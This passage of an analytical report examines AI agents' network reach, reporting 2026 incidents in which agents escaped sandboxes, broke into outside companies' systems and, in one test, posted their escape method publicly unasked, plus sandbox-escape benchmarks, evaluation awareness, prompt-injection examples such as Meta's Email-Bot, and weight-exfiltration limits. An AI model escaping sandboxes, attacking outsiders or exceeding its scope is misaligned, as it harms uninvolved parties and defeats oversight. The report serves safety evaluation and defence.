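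That detail suggests that the case belongs with AISI's. An agent doing health research would normally need to look things up, and a public statistics site is an obvious place to do so. If OpenAI had given it internet access for this purpose, the portal's public pages were within its intended reach and the non-public files were not. But in May and June, some of OpenAI's agents had approved web access and others had got online through the package service. Either kind could have reached the portal, and the task alone doesn't show which kind this one was, so the classification should stay provisional.

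The harm to the portal seems to have been limited. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor but the incident as unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

The government learned of the incident only in September, about three months after it happened. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that much of the public anger was about this delay. OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay, since emails and text messages used in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also show delays in Canberra.

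In the German case, a group of OpenAI agents took over a wiki site earlier in 2026. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune in September that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the wiki. Nolan described the events as closely parallel to those that led to the Hugging Face attack. That similarity makes it plausible that the agents reached the wiki by a route they were not meant to have, but if anyone could edit the wiki, agents with ordinary web access could also have reached it.

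### Under instruction to escape: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox could reach only a few chosen services. The model got past that limit, gained broad internet access and sent the researcher an unexpected email.

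Up to that point the model had followed instructions. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked, apparently to show that it had succeeded. This was much less harmful than a break-in at another company, but publishing a way out of a sandbox could help other agents or people repeat the escape.

This test is good evidence that the model could escape, but weak evidence of whether it would try without being asked. The posts are more informative about its behaviour, because the model was told to get out and notify one person but also used its new connection to publish, which the instruction did not permit.

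### Which cases were escapes

News coverage has tended to treat these incidents as one kind of event, in which an AI "breaks out". Only some of them involved getting past a working barrier:

| Case | Intended reach | Actual reach | Sandbox escape? | Time before the operator noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Package service | Internet and OpenAI's internal systems | Yes | 11 days from 8 July, despite earlier warnings |
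| Anthropic's four incidents | Simulated network | Internet | No | Up to about seven months |
| AISI's test | Internet | Internet | No | Three days |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Internet, including non-public files | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A few chosen services | Internet | Yes, on instruction | The model notified the researcher |

A check of the network before each run could have caught Anthropic's open connection, perhaps with a single test request. OpenAI's containers would have passed the same check because they had no direct internet access. OpenAI instead had to remove or isolate the services that could carry traffic for an agent, as its new architecture aims to do. AISI's network would also have passed, since it was working as planned.

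An agent can also break into someone else's system without escaping a sandbox. Anthropic's models did this to real companies, often with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. The only remaining barrier was then the companies' own defences, and the companies had never agreed to take part in a test.

AISI had deliberately given its agents the most network reach, yet it noticed the unintended access much sooner than Anthropic did. There are only a handful of cases, and AISI's agents used a type of traffic that was unusually easy to flag. Still, an operator who wrongly believes a network is sealed has little reason to watch for traffic leaving it, so the configuration error is less likely to be discovered.

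### Anthropic's changing explanation

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means whether a model's behaviour fits what its developers and users want. The argument was fairly strong, because Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a target. Cybersecurity exercises often include realistic-looking systems, so a model that trusted its prompt could reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

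By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and a problem with the models. Its fuller assessment in September identified two problems with the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

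The case of Mythos 5 contributed most to this change. During the incident, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of each action, such as a reply from a website, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, so the model could recognise such evidence. In the original run, however, it had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

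Anthropic also restarted the run from selected points after editing what the model had just seen. Strengthening the signs of a real network just before the model committed to uploading the package raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share that acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. This suggests that an honest mistake about the network was not the whole explanation, since correcting it should have changed the behaviour more.

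A blunt correction worked better. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it searched for a simulated way to do so. This partly supports the first reading, because if a clear and true statement had such a large effect, the false one in the prompt probably mattered too.

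These experiments are weakened by having the model continue from a transcript in which it had already started to go wrong, and by relying on other AI models to classify most of the results. Anthropic found that the earlier behavior in the transcript itself had an effect. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This is worrying for operators who rely on a sentence at the start of a run lasting many hours.

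The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently from Mythos 5 and from each other. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. The model attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

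The internal research model had been the most encouraging case in July because it stopped on its own. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Newer models have improved, though not enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

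The two readings are partly compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But an open connection can be necessary for an incident without explaining why a model used it for an attack.

### Opportunity without motive

AISI's test is the closest thing here to a comparison of motives, because all its agents had an open internet connection. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

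| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Reach alone can't explain these differences, but the numbers are small and the runs were not independent, since some agents reused what earlier ones had left online. The weaker models may also have lacked the skill to do anything similar. Errors in the task contributed too. In some runs the prompt misled the agent into believing it could succeed only by going outside the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct.

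After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness (the software around the model) of a public product, with no change to the model's underlying skill.

But a low rate is less reassuring when an operator launches tens of thousands of agents that can share what they find. Reducing the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack a hundredfold would still leave seven. A single agent had found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

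## Whether dangerous-capability tests should cover reach

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a bank's computers. The testers decide what the agent can contact while it works, and several of the 2026 incidents began in tests where they had decided badly or were mistaken about the network. Reach could also be one of the things such a test measures. Whether that makes sense depends on which of three questions the test is for:

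- What can the agent do with the connections it has?
- Can it gain connections that nobody gave it?
- Does it try to?

A model's ability to use a connection, its ability to open new ones, and its tendency to try can differ widely. It might be excellent at getting out of sandboxes but never attempt it, or attempt it constantly and fail. An operator who dislikes what an agent can do with a connection can close the connection. If the agent can open new ones, the operator needs stronger barriers, and if it tends to try, training or clearer instructions may help.

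### Working within a network policy

Most coding benchmarks give agents a permissive sandbox, while many companies run them under restrictions. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, an existing benchmark of command-line work. Every agent tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction.

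At the open level, the agent has root access (full control of its machine) and can contact any destination. The middle level removes only root access. The strict level adds a mostly read-only file system, further limits on privileges, and a proxy that blocks all but 205 allowlisted domains. The researchers adapted that allowlist from the default list for the cloud version of Claude Code.

The benchmark scores an agent only on whether it finishes the task, not on whether it obeys the limits. The operating system and the proxy enforce those limits, and nobody tells the agent about them. An agent that requests a blocked site gets an error.

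At the strict level, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, but its success rate fell by 18 points.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, because seven of the tasks require something that the strict policy forbids. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

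| Outcome | Open | No root access | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three quarters of the 7.4-point drop in success had already occurred once the agents lost root access. The allowlist, the read-only files and the extra privilege limits together lowered success by only another 1.8 points, so the network limit seems to have had little effect on success on these tasks. It probably had a larger effect on cost, since agents spent longer finding other ways to get what they needed.

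The agents rarely gave up. Those that ran into a blocked destination were refused an average of 10.5 times per run. The researchers closely read 200 strict-level runs of two tasks and attributed nearly all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code. A good programmer would do the same, but OpenAI's agents showed the same persistence in July against a barrier they were not supposed to get past.

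In the study, the 205-domain allowlist left out 21 of the 30 outside domains that the tasks' standard solutions use. Only one task became impossible solely because of these omissions, since the agent could usually get an equivalent file from a permitted site.

### Gaining new connections

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a direct test of whether agents can get past a barrier. The team, most of whom work at AISI, released the test in March 2026.

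The test puts one sandbox inside another. The agent has a shell in a container that runs in a virtual machine. The flag is in the virtual machine's files, so the agent must get out of the container to read it. If it succeeds, the virtual machine still separates it from the computer that runs the test. The researchers ask the agent in the prompt to escape but don't tell it which weakness they have planted.

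There are 18 tasks, rated from 1 to 5 according to how long a security professional with relevant experience would need. The two easiest levels should take such a person less than half an hour. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The overall results for five of the models were:

| Model | Attempts that escaped | 95% confidence interval |
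|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did well on the two easiest levels, escaped in 40% of attempts at level 3, and never succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

These results were out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, and Mythos Preview escaped at least once on every task. Its 14 failures all came in attempts where the sandbox had stopped responding. If all 90 of its attempts counted, its success rate was about 84%, compared with roughly 65% for the other three. The newer models also had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, which may explain some of the improvement.

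For an operator, at least one success is often the relevant measure. If an agent has a chance p of escaping in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping on each run. Five test runs would have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing an escape, but a company that launched 10,000 such agents would almost certainly have at least one. Five attempts per task can therefore show that a model is able to escape, but they are too few to rule it out.

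A low score can also mean that the model refused the task or stopped early. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and the researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Refusals and early stopping may also have lowered its score. In a sample of one attempt per task from the researchers' records, GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and it stopped working before using up its tokens in 92% of its failures. To measure ability alone, testers need a model that makes a full attempt at each task, which is one reason they switch safeguards off. Doing so makes the test more dangerous if the outer barrier fails.

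The benchmark covers only part of R(M, G), the reach that a model M could obtain from a starting point G. The weaknesses it tests are all of known kinds, nobody is watching for intruders, and the agent can't win by persuading a person to help. The unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents found in a package service would be outside its scope. Its success rates also don't indicate how often a well-configured sandbox fails, because the researchers put a weakness in every task. During development, though, models found four unintended ways past the researchers' own barriers, and the team had to close these gaps.

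Such discoveries also happen outside purpose-built benchmarks. Anthropic disclosed that an external partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident low severity.

### Trying to gain them

Before deploying a new Claude model, Anthropic now tests whether the model leaves a sandbox without being asked. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test. The agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, but afterwards they behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models had.

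Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, seem much lower. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model involved in several of the summer's incidents.

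The lower set of figures probably counts only agents that used what they found, which would make the two sets consistent. Which set an operator should care about depends on what the agent can reach. Reaching a folder of old test results does little harm, but even the first request to the public internet may leak information.

The fall from 39% to about 3% is large, and the gap between the two newest models is too small to mean much. The cause of the fall is less clear. Anthropic may have trained the models to respect boundaries better, or the newer models may be better at noticing that they are in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, points to a separate audit in which Anthropic examined the models' internal states. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect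 a real choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, in size or even in direction. Both directions are possible. A model that suspects a test may be on its best behaviour, in which case 3.1% is too low. Or it may take the hole in the sandbox for part of the exercise and feel free to use it, in which case the true rate is lower.

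The result also depends on what the agent has been told. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. The measures they studied include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. The tendency to reach outside can therefore change, as the network can, and a measured rate means little without the instructions the agent was given.

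### The case for stating reach with every result

Readers need to know an agent's network reach to interpret its score, and reporting it takes only a line. An agent that fails to break into a simulated company might lack the skill, or might have been unable to download a common tool. *Permission Denied* shows that restrictions can change which agent is the best choice, as well as how well they all perform. Davidovich and colleagues conclude that results from a common restricted environment should become a standard part of benchmark reports.

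The statement should give the reach the testers checked, which may differ from the reach they intended. Before July 2026, someone labeling some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in good faith would have written "no internet access" and been wrong. A label that also said how and when someone had checked the network would have been more useful, if only because writing it would have required a check.

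Test reports should cover reach along with other conditions that matter as much or more. Davidovich and colleagues also swapped the harnesses of two models. With an open network, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 71.9% of runs in Codex and 34.5% in a rival harness, a bigger difference than any agent's loss under the strict policy. Marchand and colleagues make a similar point about the number of tokens, retries and parallel runs, any of which can take a model past a capability threshold. An additional reason to report reach is that it determines who else a test could harm.

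### The case against

An allowlist of 205 domains has 2²⁰⁵ subsets, more than 10⁶¹, and each is a possible network policy. Even a coarse scheme requires many runs. Davidovich and colleagues define three settings each for network, files and privileges, which makes 27 combinations, and they tested three. Each combination takes 12 × 89 × 3 = 3,204 runs, so all 27 would take more than 86,000.

This is a good objection to testing every level of reach, but it has no force against stating the one that the testers used. Testers can also choose levels that contain one another. Let s*(M, G) be the best result that model M could achieve with reach G. An agent can always ignore a connection it doesn't need, so

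if G₁ ⊆ G₂, then s*(M, G₁) ≤ s*(M, G₂)

Testing an agent with wide network reach gives a rough upper limit on what it could do with narrower reach. The limit is only rough because extra connections can distract the agent and lower its score, or let it look up the answer, which raises the score without showing any skill. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, an estimate that is somewhat too high is safer than one that is too low.

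Configurations also change. A result obtained under one allowlist in March may not apply to any configuration in use by June, and a permitted service can add functions while the list stays the same. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with access-control schemes on a shared benchmark. Only one of the papers was mainly about controls on outgoing traffic. The enforcement schemes in the survey also do not address mistakes in the policies themselves. Little research yet helps readers apply a result from one network to another, so a precise statement of reach could suggest more understanding than exists.

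The most serious objection is that a test with live access can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Stating the agents' reach would not have protected the outsiders they contacted in AISI's test. If a norm encouraged evaluators to test agents at the widest reach they might ever have, it could cause more such incidents.

### Whether offline tests understate capability

The usual argument for live access is that the people a test imitates have it. A criminal's agent can read documentation, download tools and look up recently published flaws. An offline agent has only what it remembers and what the testers provide, so its failure may be weak evidence of what it could do online. Marchand and colleagues acknowledge that their scores might rise if agents could search the web. A company that relied on an offline failure to justify releasing a model may therefore underestimate how dangerous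 the model is.

Offline tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated network usually has a planted weakness and often has no defenders. Marchand and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as the chance of a break-in at a well-defended organisation. A live connection can also inflate a score by letting the agent find a published answer, as NIST found in its tests.

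How much offline tests understate an agent's capability probably varies a lot with the task. For the Terminal-Bench tasks, the last step to the strict policy lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points, which suggests that a long allowlist gives most of the benefit of an open network. But those tasks are ordinary technical work, and the result may not apply to an agent that is trying to break into something. Testers can close some of the gap by installing the likely tools and documentation beforehand, and then report the score as a lower estimate of what the agent could do online.

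Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of the incident but no longer is. AISI is only one institution, and it made the change after the incident, but it presumably knew better than most what its tests would lose without it.

Realism also matters in tests of whether an agent tries to get out, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently. A live connection might make the test more convincing, but it would put strangers within reach of an agent that might attack them. That seems very hard to justify when a simulated internet could answer at least part of the question.

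### Anthropic's practices for evaluators

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that Anthropic also follows. It said it singled out cyber tests because they reward an agent for being persistent and creative in getting around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

Evaluators should first make sure the model is isolated, verifying before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. People should supervise this closely, with the internet off and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

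This is like running SandboxEscapeBench on the tester's own equipment, and it is a better guide to that equipment than any published score. It depends on the model making an honest effort and then stopping when it should. Claude Mythos Preview, told to escape and contact one researcher, also posted its method on public websites, so the supervision and the lack of an internet connection are important safeguards.

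Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that a challenge is solvable in principle, and that can depend on reach. When Davidovich and colleagues replayed the 89 standard solutions under their strict policy, 50 still worked. They wrote new solutions for another 32 tasks and concluded that the last seven were impossible under that policy, which a check on an open network would have missed.

The check is limited because a task can be solvable in principle but still far too hard for the agent. OpenAI's agents were most likely to discuss the tasks that none of the company's models had solved. Evaluators can't remove such tasks from a test meant to find the limits of a model's ability, so they should expect some agents to get stuck and make sure the barriers can contain them.

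Anthropic also wants prompts to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, while "You do not have internet access" is not. The second sentence may be false, as it was in Anthropic's own incidents, whereas the instruction applies even if the agent can reach the internet.

The instruction also gives a clearer result. If an agent goes online after being told not to, the evaluator learns something about whether it respects limits. That is harder to judge when the agent was told that it can't go online, because the result then depends on what the agent believed.

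Finally, a monitor given the scope of the exercise should check the agent's reasoning, actions and traffic in real time, and should alert a person and end the run if the agent goes outside that scope. Some evaluations will still need the internet. For those, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This is sensible, though a monitor may detect a harmful request only after the agent has sent it.

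### Reach in the companies' thresholds

Large AI companies publish frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assesses Claude Opus 5.5 along the same lines and reports cyber tests separately. None of these thresholds is defined by what a model can contact or whether it can gain new connections.

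The 2025 versions of the other two frameworks also set no threshold in terms of reach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and a model's potential to undermine human control.

Anthropic's risk report does cover reach, but as part of its safeguards. It lists sandboxing among its "blocking interventions", which can stop a harmful action before it happens. If a sandbox has a connection that nobody knew about, that safeguard is weaker than the company thought, and no threshold would reflect this.

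There is good reason not to set a threshold for the connections an agent has been given, since they provide no information about the model. A threshold makes more sense for the ability to gain further connections, because that ability increases as models improve and affects which safeguards are adequate. The threshold could be as simple as whether a model can escape from a standard container with a stated weakness at least once in a stated number of attempts.

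An escape threshold would at least be easy to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on biological risk without making clear what result would have crossed the threshold, although he agrees with its decision in that case. The strongest models would probably already be over an escape threshold, since Mythos Preview succeeded on every task in SandboxEscapeBench in spring 2026. The threshold could still be useful if crossing it had a definite consequence. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default, and a framework could require this for any model that crossed the threshold.

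## What a budget for network reach could contain

Even if a framework required stronger sandboxes for stronger models, someone would still have to decide what an agent inside the sandbox may contact. A budget for that reach would include more than a list of permitted sites. Like a household budget, it would have four elements: a limit set before the agent starts, an allotment to a particular task, a record of what the agent used, and someone who must approve any increase.

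Many networks probably have only the first of these. A company may run all its coding agents behind one allowlist that an engineer wrote last year, with no log and no rule about who can add a line. The list is a useful limit, but nobody allotted it to a particular kind of task. The policies for Avalon-M1 are closer to a budget, because the researchers wrote them for particular kinds of task and could log the requests that each policy would refuse.

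### What published rules already limit

Operators and researchers have published rules on at least six aspects of an agent's reach. Most are ordinary network controls like those in Codex and Claude Code. The two less familiar rules are Anthropic's cap on how fast data can leave its systems and the restriction in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) on what an agent may combine with outbound communication.

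| What the rule limits | Example | What an operator could count |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Zarov and colleagues allow some hosts and paths and refuse the rest | Entries, though one can cover far more than another |
| Types of request | Codex cloud can limit an agent to requests that retrieve things | Nothing very useful |
| Duration | Claude Code's auto mode opens a host for a single command | Seconds or hours |
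| Data volume | Anthropic caps outbound bandwidth | Gigabytes per day |
| Credentials | Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived tokens that each work with one service | Time until expiry |
| Combination with other powers | Meta allows two of three properties in a session | Properties |

None of these rules covers all six aspects, so an operator who wanted a full budget would have to combine several of them. Only two of the aspects, time and data volume, have ordinary units.

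### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An allowlist treats each destination separately, but the danger of a connection depends on what else the agent has access to. An agent that summarises weather reports can post to a public forum without much risk. The same permission is far more dangerous for an agent that has just read a patient's medical file.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that a prompt injection needs to steal private data: the agent has access to the data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. How much outbound access is safe therefore depends partly on what the agent can read.

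Meta turned a similar idea into a rule with a limit. It defines three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have no more than two of these in one session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously, and its actions require a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. The rule's name comes from a similar policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.

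Property C is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta. An agent that can delete a company's records but cannot send anything outside would have property C without completing the trifecta.

### An email assistant under the Rule of Two

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which has all three properties because it summarises new messages, searches old ones for context and sends replies. A spammer could email it instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the spammer, and the attack would succeed if the model obeyed.

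The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. Without A, Email-Bot reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context. The user has to deal with all the mail from strangers, which for many people is most of the inbox. An attacker could also hijack a friend's account.

If Email-Bot gives up B, it can read spam and write to anyone, but it has no sensitive data to leak. Meta suggests running it this way in a test environment used for training, which is safe but doesn't help anyone with their email.

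Giving up C seems the most practical choice. Email-Bot can read everything, but it can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The spammer's instructions may mislead the model, but the resulting email isn't sent until somebody approves it. If the user sends 40 messages a day and 30 go to people on the trusted list, somebody has to check the other 10.

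A list of permitted hosts could not enforce this arrangement, because every message leaves through the same mail server. The limit has to apply to the recipients, who are within Email-Bot's transitive reach. It also has to cover other ways of sending data out. For example, if Email-Bot can open web links, it could put private text in the address of a page it requests. Meta addresses this risk in a second example, where a travel assistant may visit URLs returned by trusted sources but not ones it has constructed itself.

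An agent can also change configuration during a session, as long as it doesn't change back. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Email-Bot could look up a flight on an airline's website and then open the inbox. It could not then return to the web, because its context might contain both a stranger's instructions and the user's mail. This is about as close as the published rules come to a budget that gets used up, since opening the inbox ends the agent's right to go online until the next session.

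The rule protects an operator from outsiders who hijack an agent, but it does much less to prevent harm that an agent causes without outside prompting. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule allows a research assistant to fill in forms and send requests to any web address, provided it has no access to sensitive data. AISI's agents presumably had roughly this combination when some of them sent malicious code to strangers. A reach budget would need a separate limit on what an agent can do to outsiders.

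### How much data may leave

Anthropic introduced its bandwidth limits in 2025 as part of the ASL-3 Standard, a set of stricter safeguards for its more capable models. The limits rely on the size of a model's weights, since a thief who has broken into the company's systems still has to get a very large file out.

If the weights take up W gigabytes and at most r gigabytes can leave each day, the theft takes at least W / r days. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a hypothetical 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take at least 100 days. During that time, the defenders may notice unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected is very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

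How much this helps depends on how quickly the defenders react. OpenAI's decisive alert in July 2026 came 11 days after its agents got back onto the internet. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would have taken 110 gigabytes in that time, or 11% of the hypothetical model. At 100 gigabytes a day, the thief would have taken all of it in 10 days.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed limits of this kind in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt argued that upload limits are relatively simple to enforce and might, at the extreme, protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over the servers that run the model.

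But those servers also have to send answers to customers, so the limit can't be lower than the amount of data customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. On those figures, the limit alone delays a thief by about one day. A thief that fast would have to use the whole allowance, and customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who hid the theft in 5% of the traffic would need 20 days. Compressing customers' text to a tenth of its size would allow a limit ten times lower, which would raise the minimum from one day to ten.

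These limits protect model weights and are not a general rule for agents. According to Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 safeguards, the security measures are meant to protect weights from attackers other than states. Much of what an agent might leak is far smaller than model weights. At a steady 10 gigabytes a day, a 40-character access token would get out in less than a thousandth of a second, so a volume limit low enough to stop it would also stop nearly all other traffic.

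### Tighter networks for stronger models

OpenAI bases its limits on a model's network reach partly on the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level might, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached this level.

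According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the strictest security safeguards apply to work with Astra or specialised cyber models, and to all other cyber-related work. A weaker model therefore gets the same safeguards if its task is dangerous enough, which makes sense because a model older than Astra drove the attack on Hugging Face.

After that attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then considered each workload separately before letting it resume. It has also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that remains whether or not the current job needs it. Together with the case-by-case approval for fetching live web pages, these measures include most elements of a budget, although OpenAI gives no criteria for that approval.

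Monitoring, which supplies the record of use, also increases with capability. In August, for models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Tighter limits also caused delays. Many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

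A model can also gain reach as evidence about its behaviour accumulates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models in the research stage now train without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI then tests whether a model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. After a safety review, employees can use the model with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI can also withdraw permissions, because its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to halt.

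An employee's agent with both kinds of access could easily have all three of Meta's properties, and the Rule of Two would then require supervision. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools, which might count as another "reliable means of validation" under Meta's rule, but only if the monitoring is reliable.

Tying an agent's network reach to its capability works only if the capability rating is up to date. A written rule would have helped AISI only if someone had rated the newer models before the test.

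### Whether reach adds up

If h(G) is the worst harm an agent could do with network reach G, then h(G₁ ∪ G₂) can be smaller or larger than h(G₁) + h(G₂). It can be smaller because connections overlap. If an agent has a proxy that can fetch any web page, a second such proxy adds almost nothing. It can be larger because connections can be combined. Read-only access to a customer database and permission to post on a public forum may each be fairly safe, but an agent with both could publish the database.

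A single connection can also give an agent access to the whole internet. OpenAI's agents got online through a package service that would have looked like a very small allotment in a budget. Cloud infrastructure and private network links may also provide a way out, according to OpenAI's technical report.

This is a strong objection to any total, but a budget can do without one. Wartime ration books allotted sugar, butter and meat separately, without needing a combined total. A reach budget can give each service its own entry and add rules about combinations, as Meta does. The operator can also describe a service by what it can contact. An entry that read "package service, with its own internet connection" might have prompted somebody to ask whether the agents needed that connection. Such descriptions help more with routes the operator knows about than with unknown flaws, so the entry would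 still depend on the barriers around the service.

The Rule of Two has a related weakness, because it applies to one session at a time. Suppose one agent reads private files and strangers' emails but cannot send anything. It saves a summary in a shared folder. A second agent, which can send messages and is supposed to read only trusted material, opens the summary and follows a stranger's instruction contained in it. Each session seems to have only two properties, but together they complete the attack.

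Meta's example of an internal coding agent gives a partial answer, because a filter screens that agent's data by who wrote it. The filter would catch the summary if it traced the text back to the stranger's email, but not if the filter recorded only that a trusted agent had saved the file.

### Whether counting misleads

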